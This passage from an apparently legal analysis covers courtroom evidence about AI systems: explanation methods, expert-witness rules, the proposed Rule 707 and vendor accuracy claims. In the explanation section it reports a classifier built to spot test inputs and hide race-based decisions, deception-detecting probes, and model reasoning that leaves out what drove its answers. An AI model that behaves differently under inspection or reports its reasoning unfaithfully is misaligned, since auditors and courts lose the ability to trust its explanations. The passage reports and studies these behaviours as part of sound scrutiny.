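It is harder for a claimant to find out why a model rejected her. Cen and colleagues point out that many explanations may fit the same outputs, and that only some of them would make anyone liable. Four kinds of evidence might narrow down the explanations.

**Feature attribution** divides a score among the factors behind it. A popular version uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The examiner adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each makes. Suppose a credit tool deducts 60 points from applicants who have both a short credit history and a recent missed payment, and nothing from those with only one. Whichever factor the examiner adds second triggers the full deduction, so each factor averages a deduction of 30 points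 across the two orders.

An applicant told that the missed payment lowered her score by 30 points may think that clearing it would restore 30, when it would restore all 60. If the legal question is what would have changed the decision, the examiner should change one factor at a time and rerun the tool. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that handing over a complex formula does not explain a decision. It suggested that describing how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

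Attributions can also be manipulated. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues attacked two widely used methods, which feed a model artificial variations of real cases. Using data from COMPAS, they built a classifier that judged real defendants by race alone. It switched to a harmless rule when it detected an artificial case, so the explanations could point to an irrelevant factor. An examiner can make this deception harder by using only realistic cases and checking the frozen model's answers against its logs. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau raised a more ordinary concern in 2022, warning lenders that such explanations are approximations whose accuracy they must be able to validate.

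**Probes** are simple classifiers that detect information in a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes an input. A researcher records the activations for labelled examples and trains the probe to predict the labels from them. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), trained probes to recognise deceptive answers from a Llama model. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in the paper's tests.

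The chance that a flag is right also depends on how common deception is. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then among a million answers the probe will flag about 950 deceptive ones and about 9,990 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven will be right.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses, or learn the labels by itself. Hewitt and Liang tested for the second problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). One type of probe identified words' parts of speech with about 97% accuracy, but the same type scored about 93% when the researchers gave the words random labels. A hiring model's activations may well reveal an applicant's race, but an expert needs further evidence to show that race affected the decision.

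In an **intervention**, researchers change a model's activations and record how the output changes. Karvonen and Marks used interventions to study hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). Adding realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, produced gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, favouring Black and female candidates. The researchers then found and neutralised activation patterns linked to race and gender in the models whose weights they had. This reduced the gaps to typically below 1%, and always below 2.5%.

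This is closer to proof of a cause, because the researchers changed one thing and the decisions changed. But the altered model is not quite the one that made the original decisions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that an intervention can produce the expected result through a pathway that is normally dormant. The model may also compensate for a disabled part, so a small effect does not prove that the part was unimportant.

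**Written reasoning** is the step-by-step text that many models produce before they answer. It is by far the easiest of the four to obtain and read to a jury. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints in test questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Karvonen and Marks similarly found biased decisions with no sign of bias in the written reasoning.

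Those models are from 2025, and newer ones may differ, but Anthropic's mistaken first account of its cybersecurity incidents also relied on what its models had written. If a model's written reasoning mentions an applicant's age, that is a good reason to investigate further, but leaving it out is very weak evidence that age played no part.

### An intervention under Rule 702

Suppose a hiring model's interview rate for graduates of historically Black colleges is 6 percentage points lower than for other applicants with similar records. The vendor says the model is responding to the courses those colleges offer. The claimants' expert uses applications that differ only in the applicant's name to find an activation pattern that tracks race. When she neutralises the pattern, the gap falls to 1 point. She wants to testify that information about race caused most of the gap.

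The judge would first ask whether the opinion helps. It may add little at the first step of a disparate impact claim, where the claimants must link the gap to the tool but do not have to show why the tool produced it. In a claim that the employer treated people differently because of race, the opinion directly addresses the vendor's explanation.

The expert's opinion must also rest on sufficient facts and data. She needs the frozen version of the model that the employer used, with its settings, and a good number of the employer's real applications. Running 4,000 of those applications through that version would probably be sufficient, but running invented résumés through this year's model probably wouldn't be.

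The method is the most difficult part. She should neutralise random patterns of the same size. If the gap then stays between 5 and 7 points, general damage to the model is unlikely to explain her result. She should also check that the altered model still separates strong applicants from weak ones. Published success in reducing bias shows that the technique works as a repair, but not that it identifies causes correctly.

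She needs a validation study for that. Colleagues could train 40 small models, half penalising race and half penalising a course subject that is more common at these colleges, and ask her to sort them without telling her which is which. If she sorts 38 correctly, the court can consider an error rate of 5%, though small models may be easier to sort than the one in dispute. Without such a test, a judge would have good grounds to exclude her opinion.

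Finally, her conclusion must not go beyond what her tests showed. She could say that a pattern linked to race accounts for about 5 of the 6 points in this version, but not that the model intended to discriminate. She could say that a particular applicant was denied an interview because of race only if neutralising the pattern changed that applicant's own result. If the model's answers vary at random, the result would have to change consistently over many runs.

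## Qualifying and questioning expert witnesses

An expert's tests of an AI system become evidence only if the judge lets the expert describe them. In US federal civil cases, the judge usually decides this before trial, after the other side has read the expert's report, questioned the expert under oath, and asked the judge to exclude whatever it thinks fails Rule 702.

The 2023 amendment wrote into the rule a burden of proof that Furman traces to a 1987 Supreme Court decision, *Bourjaily v. United States*. It also changed the rule's last requirement. Judges used to ask whether the expert had reliably applied the method, and they now ask whether the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of it. They therefore have to compare what the expert wants to tell the jury with what the tests support. For example, an expert who measured an error rate of 12% can report it, but she needs more than that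 figure to call the system unfit for use.

*EcoFactor v. Google* (2025), a patent dispute over smart thermostats, shows how strictly courts can screen expert testimony. A jury awarded about $20 million after an expert testified that earlier licensees had agreed to a particular royalty rate. The full Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, read the licences and found that they did not support the testimony. It ruled that the trial judge should have kept the expert's opinion from the jury and ordered a new trial on damages.

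Judges who need a grounding in the technology can consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. Its fourth edition, published at the end of 2025, has a chapter on AI.

### Four decisions about one error rate

Suppose a state uses a program to flag unemployment claims as fraudulent. An expert for the affected claimants wants to testify that 40% of the flags are wrong, because she reviewed 400 flagged claims and found no fraud in 160.

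| What the judge decides | Questions to put to the expert |
|---|---|
| Is she qualified for this question? | Have you tested a system of this kind before? Which parts of your opinion depend on someone else's expertise? |
| Are the data sufficient? | Which version and settings did these cases come from? How did you choose the cases? What did you ask for and not receive? |
| Is the method reliable? | How do you know the right answer in each case? Who else uses this method, and how often is it wrong? What result would have changed your mind? |
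| Did she apply it reliably here? | Can someone else repeat the work from your files? What did you change after seeing the results? Does any sentence in your report go further than your figures? |

Under the rule, an expert can qualify through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, so a programmer without a degree may qualify where a well-known professor does not. A computer scientist can testify about how often the program disagrees with a careful review. But judging whether a claimant who misreported a week's pay committed fraud or made a mistake takes knowledge of unemployment claims, so that testimony may need to come from a former claims examiner. The judges in *Pickett* wanted computer scientists as well as DNA specialists for a similar reason.

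A vendor's engineer can testify as an ordinary witness about what he saw and did, such as when the company installed an update. If he adds that the update could not have affected accuracy, he is giving an expert opinion, which has to satisfy Rule 702.

If the expert drew the 400 cases at random, they are enough for a fairly precise estimate, with a 95% range of about 35% to 45%. But if the cases came from people who had contacted the claimants' lawyers, wrongly flagged people are probably overrepresented, and adding another 4,000 such cases would not correct this.

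The method needs more scrutiny than the sample size, because the 40% figure depends on a person's judgment about each claim. Two reviewers could assess all 400 separately. Suppose each finds fraud in 60% of the claims, and they agree on 85%. Some of that agreement is luck. If they had labelled claims at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

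κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.85 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is respectable, but the reviewers still disagree about 60 claims. The program's error rate in the sample would be 32.5% if all 60 were fraudulent and 47.5% if none were. This range is wider than the one from sampling error, and an expert who reports only the sampling error makes her figure look more certain than it is.

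In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether a method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, what standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it. A double review of case files does well on most of these factors. Newer interpretability methods will often be weak on error rate and acceptance.

Finally, the judge decides whether the opinion fits the data. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between it and the data is too great. If the 400 claims date from 2025, the expert can say that roughly 40% of that year's flags were wrong, but that figure alone does not establish the error rate for 2023 or show that a particular claimant was honest.

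### The missing expert in Michigan

The workers who sued over MiDAS, Michigan's program for detecting unemployment fraud, had a similar case but no independent expert to present it, because the court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* barred theirs on disclosure grounds. Federal procedure requires a party to hand over, in advance, a report containing every opinion a hired expert will give, the reasons for each, and the data the expert considered. A party that fails to do this generally can't use the expert's evidence unless the failure was justified or harmless.

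The requirement to serve a complete report by the deadline is fair, since the other side needs time to check the work. It is harder to meet in a dispute over software, because the claimants may receive the data only shortly before the report is due. They should then ask the judge to move the deadline, because serving an incomplete report and hoping to add to it later is much riskier.

The main evidence of error came from the state itself, which reviewed more than 22,000 of the program's fraud determinations and found that 93% involved no fraud. Findings like these can reach a civil jury without an expert, because US hearsay rules make an exception for the results of official investigations unless the other side shows they are untrustworthy. The error rate is also so high that most objections to the review's method would not change the conclusion that the program was usually wrong. Even if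 one in four of the claimants cleared by the reviewers had committed fraud, about 70% of the determinations would still have been mistaken.

But the figure could not show why MiDAS was wrong. The workers alleged several faults, including that the program could spread a worker's pay evenly over weeks in which he had earned nothing, making honest reports look false. They also alleged that it sent out questionnaires and treated a failure to reply as fraud. Because the defendants included software companies as well as state officials, it mattered which fault had caused the errors and who had introduced it. An expert with the files could have randomly sampled 500 mistaken determinations and recorded what caused each error. If most came from unanswered questionnaires, the claim would be strongest against whoever had chosen to treat a missing reply as fraud.

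### Experts who relied on AI

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law against election deepfakes, the state offered a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies technology and deception. The declaration cited two articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock explained that he had drafted parts of it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and had not noticed the invented references, but he stood by his conclusions. In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to let Minnesota file a corrected one. She held that the false citations had destroyed Hancock's credibility, though she did not doubt his qualifications.

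A few months later a similar problem arose in *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers are suing over song lyrics. Olivia Chen, an Anthropic data scientist, had submitted a declaration about how many user exchanges with Claude the parties should sample. One of its citations gave a title and authors that did not exist. Anthropic's lawyers said that the article was real, and that Claude had introduced the errors when one of them asked it to format the citation. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck out the paragraph containing the citation and said the error undermined the rest of the declaration.

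The citation mattered because the parties disagreed about sample size, which has to be large when the event is rare. To estimate a rate p to within a fraction e of its true value, with 95% confidence, an expert needs about

n = 3.84 × (1 − p) ÷ (p × e²).

If one exchange in 10,000 contains lyrics, measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 960,000 exchanges, and measuring it to within 10% takes about 3.8 million. Any statistician could confirm this without the article, so the false citation did not make the argument wrong. But a judge who can't check the calculation has to rely on the witness being careful, and citing an article that nobody opened is evidence of carelessness.

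The difference between the two rulings seems about right. The articles Hancock cited to support his opinions matched no real ones, while Chen's lawyers could produce the article she had meant to cite.

Experts have also used AI for calculations. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a family trust, a damages expert had checked his figures with Microsoft's Copilot. He could not remember what he had asked it or explain how it worked. The judge asked Copilot on three computers what a $250,000 investment in a certain fund would have grown to, and got about $949,000, $948,000 and $951,000. The differences are small, but a spreadsheet would have given the same correct answer every time. The court held that a party planning to offer AI-generated evidence must disclose this and may have to defend the evidence at a *Frye* hearing.

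Lawyers should ask every expert, whatever her subject, whether she used AI and for what. If she did, they need the prompts and outputs. Someone should also open every source she cites, which would take an afternoon for most reports.

### Proposed Rule 707

A party can avoid these questions by not calling an expert. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the culprit. No rule squarely prevents this, according to the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The federal committee on evidence rules drafted Rule 707 to address this problem, but the rule would cover little of the evidence in AI cases, as the table shows.

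| Evidence | What governs it |
|---|---|
| An officer reports a facial recognition match but does not know how the program works | Proposed Rule 707 |
| An expert relies on the same match in her opinion | Rule 702 |
| An applicant offers a log to show that a hiring tool scored her | The ordinary rules on relevance and authenticity |
| A defendant says that AI fabricated a video of him | The rules on authenticity, and a separate draft on deepfakes |

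The version published in August 2025 required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's standards if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. It exempted "simple scientific instruments". The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reports that it held two hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments.

Above the Law reports that plaintiffs' class action lawyers and companies' in-house counsel, who rarely agree with each other, both objected to the proposed rule at the first hearing. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, called the rule too broad. The law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered machine-generated evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future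 needs. The American Bar Association also considered the rule redundant (Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026)). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which promotes free enterprise, argued that the text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.

The redundancy argument is hard to reconcile with Rule 702, which covers testimony from a witness qualified as an expert and so leaves a gap when AI output is offered without one. Parties may not be exploiting that gap, however. In U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), one witness reported finding no case in which anyone had offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert, and thought that doing so would be risky.

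That observation concerns generative AI, but the rule would also cover older tools such as facial recognition. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, among others, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers also endorsed the rule, in a letter described in its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. A defendant who can't afford an expert has the most to lose when an officer presents a match without explaining how the tool produced it, and such a case may never produce a written ruling for researchers to find.

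### The redraft of May 2026

The committee rewrote the proposal to address the main complaints. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, and requires reasonable notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. A court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in "exceptional circumstances." This restriction makes the rule less likely to encourage parties to do without experts.

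Furman also sets out a draft note to guide judges. Besides the points about training data and validation described earlier, judges would consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators can get access to it, for example through research licences. A vendor that forbids outside testing could therefore make its product's output harder to use in court, which would give police forces and other customers a reason to insist on access before they buy.

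The note is less satisfactory on systems that nobody can explain. It says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the method has not been shown to be reliable. It then allows an expert to overcome this by describing how the developer trained the system and proving a low error rate. Since nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches a particular result, many of the systems in dispute would need this exception. The validation study would then decide most cases, and judges would again have to ask who ran it, on which version of the system and on what data.

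An expert might satisfy the judge at a hearing but never appear at trial, so the jury would see the system's output with nobody to cross-examine. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that campaigns on court procedure, asked the committee to consider whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence (LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*). The draft note suggests that the opponent could call an expert or show that the system had produced contradictory outputs. The second approach could be quite effective with a language model, because jurors would need little help to see the problem if the same prompt produced "match" 70 times and "no match" 30 times.

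### No federal rule yet

On 7 May 2026 the committee agreed that the redraft would need another round of public comment. It decided not to request comment because it first wanted technology experts to examine the draft and advise on whether any rule was necessary. That decision put Rule 707, in any form, more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

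The committee met in Boston on 15 October and started with deepfakes. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a panel that included staff from OpenAI and Meta. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in future. If she is right, an expert who claims to recognise a fake by examining the image will struggle to meet Rule 702's requirement of a reliable method. The expert would have to rely on other evidence, such as missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps or gaps in the record of who held the file.

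Under the draft rule on deepfakes, a party alleging that an item is fabricated would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than courts normally apply to authenticity. The committee has not approved the draft.

No version of Rule 707 is in force or out for public comment. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, amid worries about the burden on lawyers and disagreement over how to define AI. For now, a party who wants to exclude AI output offered without an expert witness has to argue that Rule 702 applies anyway or, as a separate ground, that the risk of misleading the jury outweighs the output's value.

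Bellin would use the hearsay rule instead. Witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them to prove it is true, and he would extend this to what an AI system told them. The committee considers hearsay a poor fit, since the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program. That limitation seems a better reason to exclude the output than to leave the hearsay rule unchanged. Bellin's approach would stop the officer from repeating ChatGPT's output in court, without a new test of reliability. It might do less about routine business software, because hearsay law has an exception for business records, and a company could argue that its tool's scores qualify.

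Other places may act sooner. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee is drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected in November 2026. Bellin writes that US states have not reached a consensus.

### Reducing partisanship

Even honest experts can end up favoring the side that pays them, partly because lawyers choose people whose views they like. Neutral experts appointed under Rule 706, mentioned earlier as a way to protect confidential data, can also help reduce this bias. The judge can appoint someone the parties agree on or choose an expert independently. The expert reports her findings to both sides, and either side can question her before trial, call her as a witness and cross-examine her. The parties can still bring their own experts. In most civil cases the judge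 decides how the parties split the neutral expert's fee, and could order a large vendor to pay most of it.

Judges seldom appoint their own experts. When Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal judges for a 1993 Federal Judicial Center report, only about a fifth had ever done so. Many judges prefer to leave the evidence to the parties. Jurors may also give too much weight to an expert if they learn that the court chose her.

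A special master works for the judge and can supervise discovery, hold hearings and recommend findings, to which the parties may object. This role is useful when the lawyers do not know what to ask for. In a privacy case against Facebook, the special master was Daniel Garrie, who is trained in both law and computer science. In 2022 he asked two Facebook engineers where the company stored information on individual users. One testified that he did not think any single person could answer that. Someone with Garrie's background can follow up by asking about each system, while a busy judge may have to wait for another round of letters from the lawyers. In the dispute over ChatGPT's logs, a special master with technical training might have found out much earlier what OpenAI could search.

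Australian courts often have the parties' experts meet without the lawyers and write a joint report listing what they agree on, what they dispute and why. The experts then give evidence side by side, so the judge can put the same question to each and let them challenge each other's answers.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission's case against Trivago shows how experts can help a court understand a confidential algorithm. Trivago compares hotel prices from different booking sites, and its television advertisements suggested that it would help people find the cheapest. Its website displayed one offer for each hotel most prominently. Experts for both sides could analyse the ranking algorithm and the underlying data. The evidence showed that the fee a booking site paid for each click was a significant factor in choosing the most prominent offer. In 66.8% of listings, a more expensive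 offer took the top position over a cheaper one. The Federal Court found in January 2020 that Trivago had misled consumers. An appeal failed later that year, and in 2022 the court imposed a penalty of A$44.7 million.

The question suited joint work because the experts could answer it by counting. They did not have to explain why Trivago had designed the algorithm as it did, and the public did not need to see the formula. The 66.8% figure does not measure how much more the promoted rooms cost, but the claim was about what Trivago had led consumers to expect.

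Joint reports are less reliable when the experts share a blind spot or when one is more forceful than the other. Both sides also need an expert with the same access, and a tenant or job applicant may be unable to afford one. US judges could use the method more than they do, at least in hearings and trials without a jury, since federal rules already let them control how witnesses give evidence. In the unemployment example, two experts working from the same 400 files could probably resolve most of their 60 disagreements in a day, and the judge would decide only the rest.

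## Checking what vendors say about their systems

Experts often start from a figure the vendor has already published, such as an accuracy rate of 98%. The figure may be correct but come from testing an older version of the system, or from testing it on different people or an easier task than those in dispute. Six questions expose most of these problems. The table applies them to a New York study of COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) cites that study in the tool's favour.

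| Question | Why it matters | The New York study |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test? | A vendor can pick easy cases or publish only its best run | A state agency, not the vendor |
| On which version and settings? | An update or a new threshold can change the error rate | The court did not establish whether Wisconsin used the same version |
| On which people? | Accuracy can fall on a different group | People on probation in New York |
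| By which measure? | A tool can do well on one measure and badly on another | "71% accuracy", probably a measure of how well the tool ranks people |
| With how many cases? | Getting 95 of 100 right is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 89% to 98% | The court gave no number |
| What was left out? | Failed runs, refusals or poor results for one group may be missing | The violence scale, on which Eric Loomis also scored high |

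Researchers usually judge risk tools by how often they give a person who reoffended a higher score than one who did not. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. If the 71% is a figure of this kind, it does not mean that 71% of the tool's predictions came true, and it does not show how many people with Loomis's score reoffend.

The share of flagged defendants who reoffend can differ between states even when the tool ranks people equally well in both. Suppose a tool flags 60% of the defendants who will reoffend and 20% of those who will not. In a state where 500 of 1,000 defendants reoffend, it flags 300 of them and 100 others, so 75% of the people it flags reoffend. In a state where only 300 of 1,000 reoffend, it flags 180 of them and 140 others, and the share drops to 56%. A judge in the second state who relied on a study from the first would overestimate the risk that a flagged defendant will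 reoffend.

### The score in *State v. Loomis*

Prosecutors in La Crosse County said that Loomis was the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, which cover pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

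Loomis argued that he could not check his risk score because its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin replied that he could check the 21 answers listed in his report, such as the number of times police had arrested him, and could argue that other facts made the score wrong. The court also thought judges needed more than intuition when sentencing. The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

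Correct answers to a risk assessment's questions do not show that the program gives them the right weight. Loomis could confirm that police had arrested him 12 times without learning how much those arrests raised his score. Cen and colleagues point out that his own answers and general studies could not show whether the rating reflected his history, a pattern in some group he belonged to, or a mismatch between Wisconsin's population and the one used to develop the tool. Nobody validates a judge's intuition, though, so replacing a tool whose errors are known with a judge's guess is not obviously fairer.

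Research on COMPAS had mixed results. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. In a 2010 study for the same system, the general scale scored 0.70, which is the conventional standard, and the violence scale scored lower. Another study found that a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests did as well as COMPAS.

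The court wrote that it was in no position to judge the science. It had also refused to accept a brief from Northpointe about the tool's accuracy. Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the refusal a mistake, because the court "needed all the help it could get".

The court responded by requiring the written warning described earlier. Besides the lack of a Wisconsin study, the warning must mention that the method is secret, that scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, that some studies raise questions about race, and that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing. Judges may consider a score when assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, but not when deciding whether to imprison someone or for how long. These rules are hard to apply separately, since a judge who thinks a defendant cannot live safely in the community will usually choose prison.

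The warning also gives no figures, so a judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" about race cannot tell whether to treat a score of 8 as a 7 or to ignore it. Abrahamson wanted judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least show whether they had understood the warning. A Wisconsin study would have done more for accuracy than the warning or the explanations, though a court deciding one man's appeal may have little power to order the state to conduct one.

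The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, and American courts have generally continued to allow risk scores. In *State v. Gordon* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court let a sentencing judge consider one, and refused to hear a due process objection that the defendant had not raised at sentencing. Defendants have had more success when they asked to see the assessment itself. In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas appeals court ruled that a man was entitled to see the complete LSI-R assessment that determined how strictly the state supervised his probation. The LSI-R adds up the answers to 54 questions, so a defendant who has them can check the total by hand, but a defendant scored by COMPAS could not do so even with the complete assessment.

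### Advertised accuracy

A company that advertises in the United States needs evidence for a factual claim before making it. A regulator can therefore succeed by showing that the company had no adequate test, without measuring the product itself.

Workado offered a detector of AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, traces the figure to an undergraduate thesis. Students in Norway had built the underlying model to recognise research abstracts written by ChatGPT, and had published their test results. The 98.3% came from tests on academic writing, but Workado promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain text. On non-academic writing, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

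The FTC compared Workado's advertisement with the students' results, and took the lack of any test on the kind of text customers submitted as proof that Workado had no basis for its figure. It did not report any tests of its own on the detector.

The 53% needs to be read as carefully as the 98%. It is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, although an FTC press release describes it as the accuracy rate that independent testing found on general-purpose content. The testers were independent of Workado, but they had built the model. If this figure and the 74.5% came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly recognised about 96% of the human texts. A coin toss, to which the complaint compares the detector, would get only half of the human texts right. A student accused of cheating needs to know how often the detector flags human work, and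 neither the advertisement nor the complaint gives that rate.

Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order 3-0. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) says the company must describe its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making an accuracy claim, so customers can now ask the six questions themselves.

IntelliVision's facial recognition software lets people unlock home security systems with their faces. The company claimed that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, was trained on millions of faces and had "zero gender or racial bias". In this case the FTC could use another organization's measurements, because IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that tests many vendors' algorithms and publishes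 the results.

IntelliVision's rankings in NIST's tests did not support its claim that the accuracy of its facial recognition software was "one of the highest." According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, none of the company's algorithms was in NIST's top 100 in December 2023 by false non-match rate, which is how often software fails to match two pictures of the same person. Error rates also differed by sex and region of birth. The ranking depends on the measure, and Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that a 2022 algorithm ranked 74th and 95th in two NIST tests of searching a database.

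The claim about training data was simpler to check. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images, which added no new people to the data.

On bias, the FTC relied partly on NIST's results and partly on the company's lack of any test supporting its claim. In a statement added to the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the agency's chairman, wrote that equal error rates are not necessarily the best definition of an unbiased system, which was also the issue in the dispute over COMPAS. But IntelliVision had not said what it meant by "bias", so it had to support every reasonable interpretation, a burden vendors can avoid by stating which measure they use.

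Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) dates the final order to January 2025. The order forbids IntelliVision from making such claims without competent and reliable testing. The company must also keep anything that contradicts its test results. That requirement addresses what a vendor left out, which is the hardest of the six questions because outsiders rarely learn the answer.

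Texas challenged a claim that would be very expensive to prove. Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model makes up. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company also claimed a "critical" rate below 0.001%, which is the same rate expressed as a percentage.

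By the 3 ÷ n rule, reviewers would have to read 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than one in 100,000. At five minutes per summary, that would take one clinician more than 12 years. If Pieces counted errors per statement rather than per summary, and a summary contains 20 statements, one error in 100,000 statements means roughly one faulty summary in 5,000. Among the 5.4 million summaries Pieces had produced, about 1,080 would be faulty instead of 54.

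The attorney general's office said its investigation had found the figures "likely inaccurate", but it did not announce an error rate of its own, so outsiders cannot tell whether it counted errors or just found Pieces' evidence too weak. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its error rate accurately.

Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) reports that the settlement requires Pieces to disclose what its metrics mean and how it calculates them. The company can instead hire an independent auditor, according to Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. Pieces paid no penalty. The settlement is weak evidence that the product was unsafe, but it helps show what a hospital should ask before buying such a product.

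### Deployers that never checked

A deployer can be at fault for accepting a vendor's assurances even if nobody proves them wrong. *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), a Court of Appeal decision for England and Wales, arose from a South Wales Police pilot of live facial recognition. The software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and automatically deleted those that did not match. Edward Bridges argued that the force had neglected its duty under the Equality Act to consider how its policies might affect people of different races and sexes.

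In reply, the police relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, 82 of them true and 208 false. He classed about 98% of the people in each group as white north European and saw no bias. The Court of Appeal held that this was not enough, because the officer did not know who had walked past without setting off an alert.

About 205 of the false alerts were for people in the officer's main group, and only about three were for people outside it. These counts don't show which group had the higher false alert rate, because that depends on how many people from each group walked past. If 100,000 people from the main group walked past, for example, their rate would be about 0.2%. Three false alerts would be a rate of 0.3% among 1,000 other people, but 0.03% among 10,000.

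His figures by sex should have prompted a closer look. Alerts for women were false 82% of the time, compared with 66% for men. The gap would be about three standard deviations if the alerts were independent, but they were not, because a number of the women's false alerts matched the same two faces.

The police also had a statement from Paul Roberts, an executive in the vendor's corporate group. He said that the training data included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its exact make-up was commercially sensitive. Even perfectly balanced training data would not guarantee equal error rates. Anil Jain, a computer scientist whose evidence Bridges used, said such a description was not enough to rule out bias, but acknowledged that he could not tell whether this software was biased.

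The court accepted that it had seen no evidence of bias in the software, but it ruled against the police because they had neither checked for bias themselves nor had anyone independent do so. They could not delegate this duty to a vendor. Having officers review each match did not satisfy the duty either, since people misidentify faces too. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, describe the underlying problem as how to divide the burden of testing between the government and the person affected. It makes sense for the police to take the first step, since they can insist on tests before they buy software.

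The police can run such a test with volunteers, so they do not need to keep data on the public. A 2023 National Physical Laboratory study of a later version of the software found no significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at matching thresholds of 0.6 or higher, but more false alerts for Black people at lower thresholds. Anyone who claims the software is unbiased therefore needs to state the threshold.

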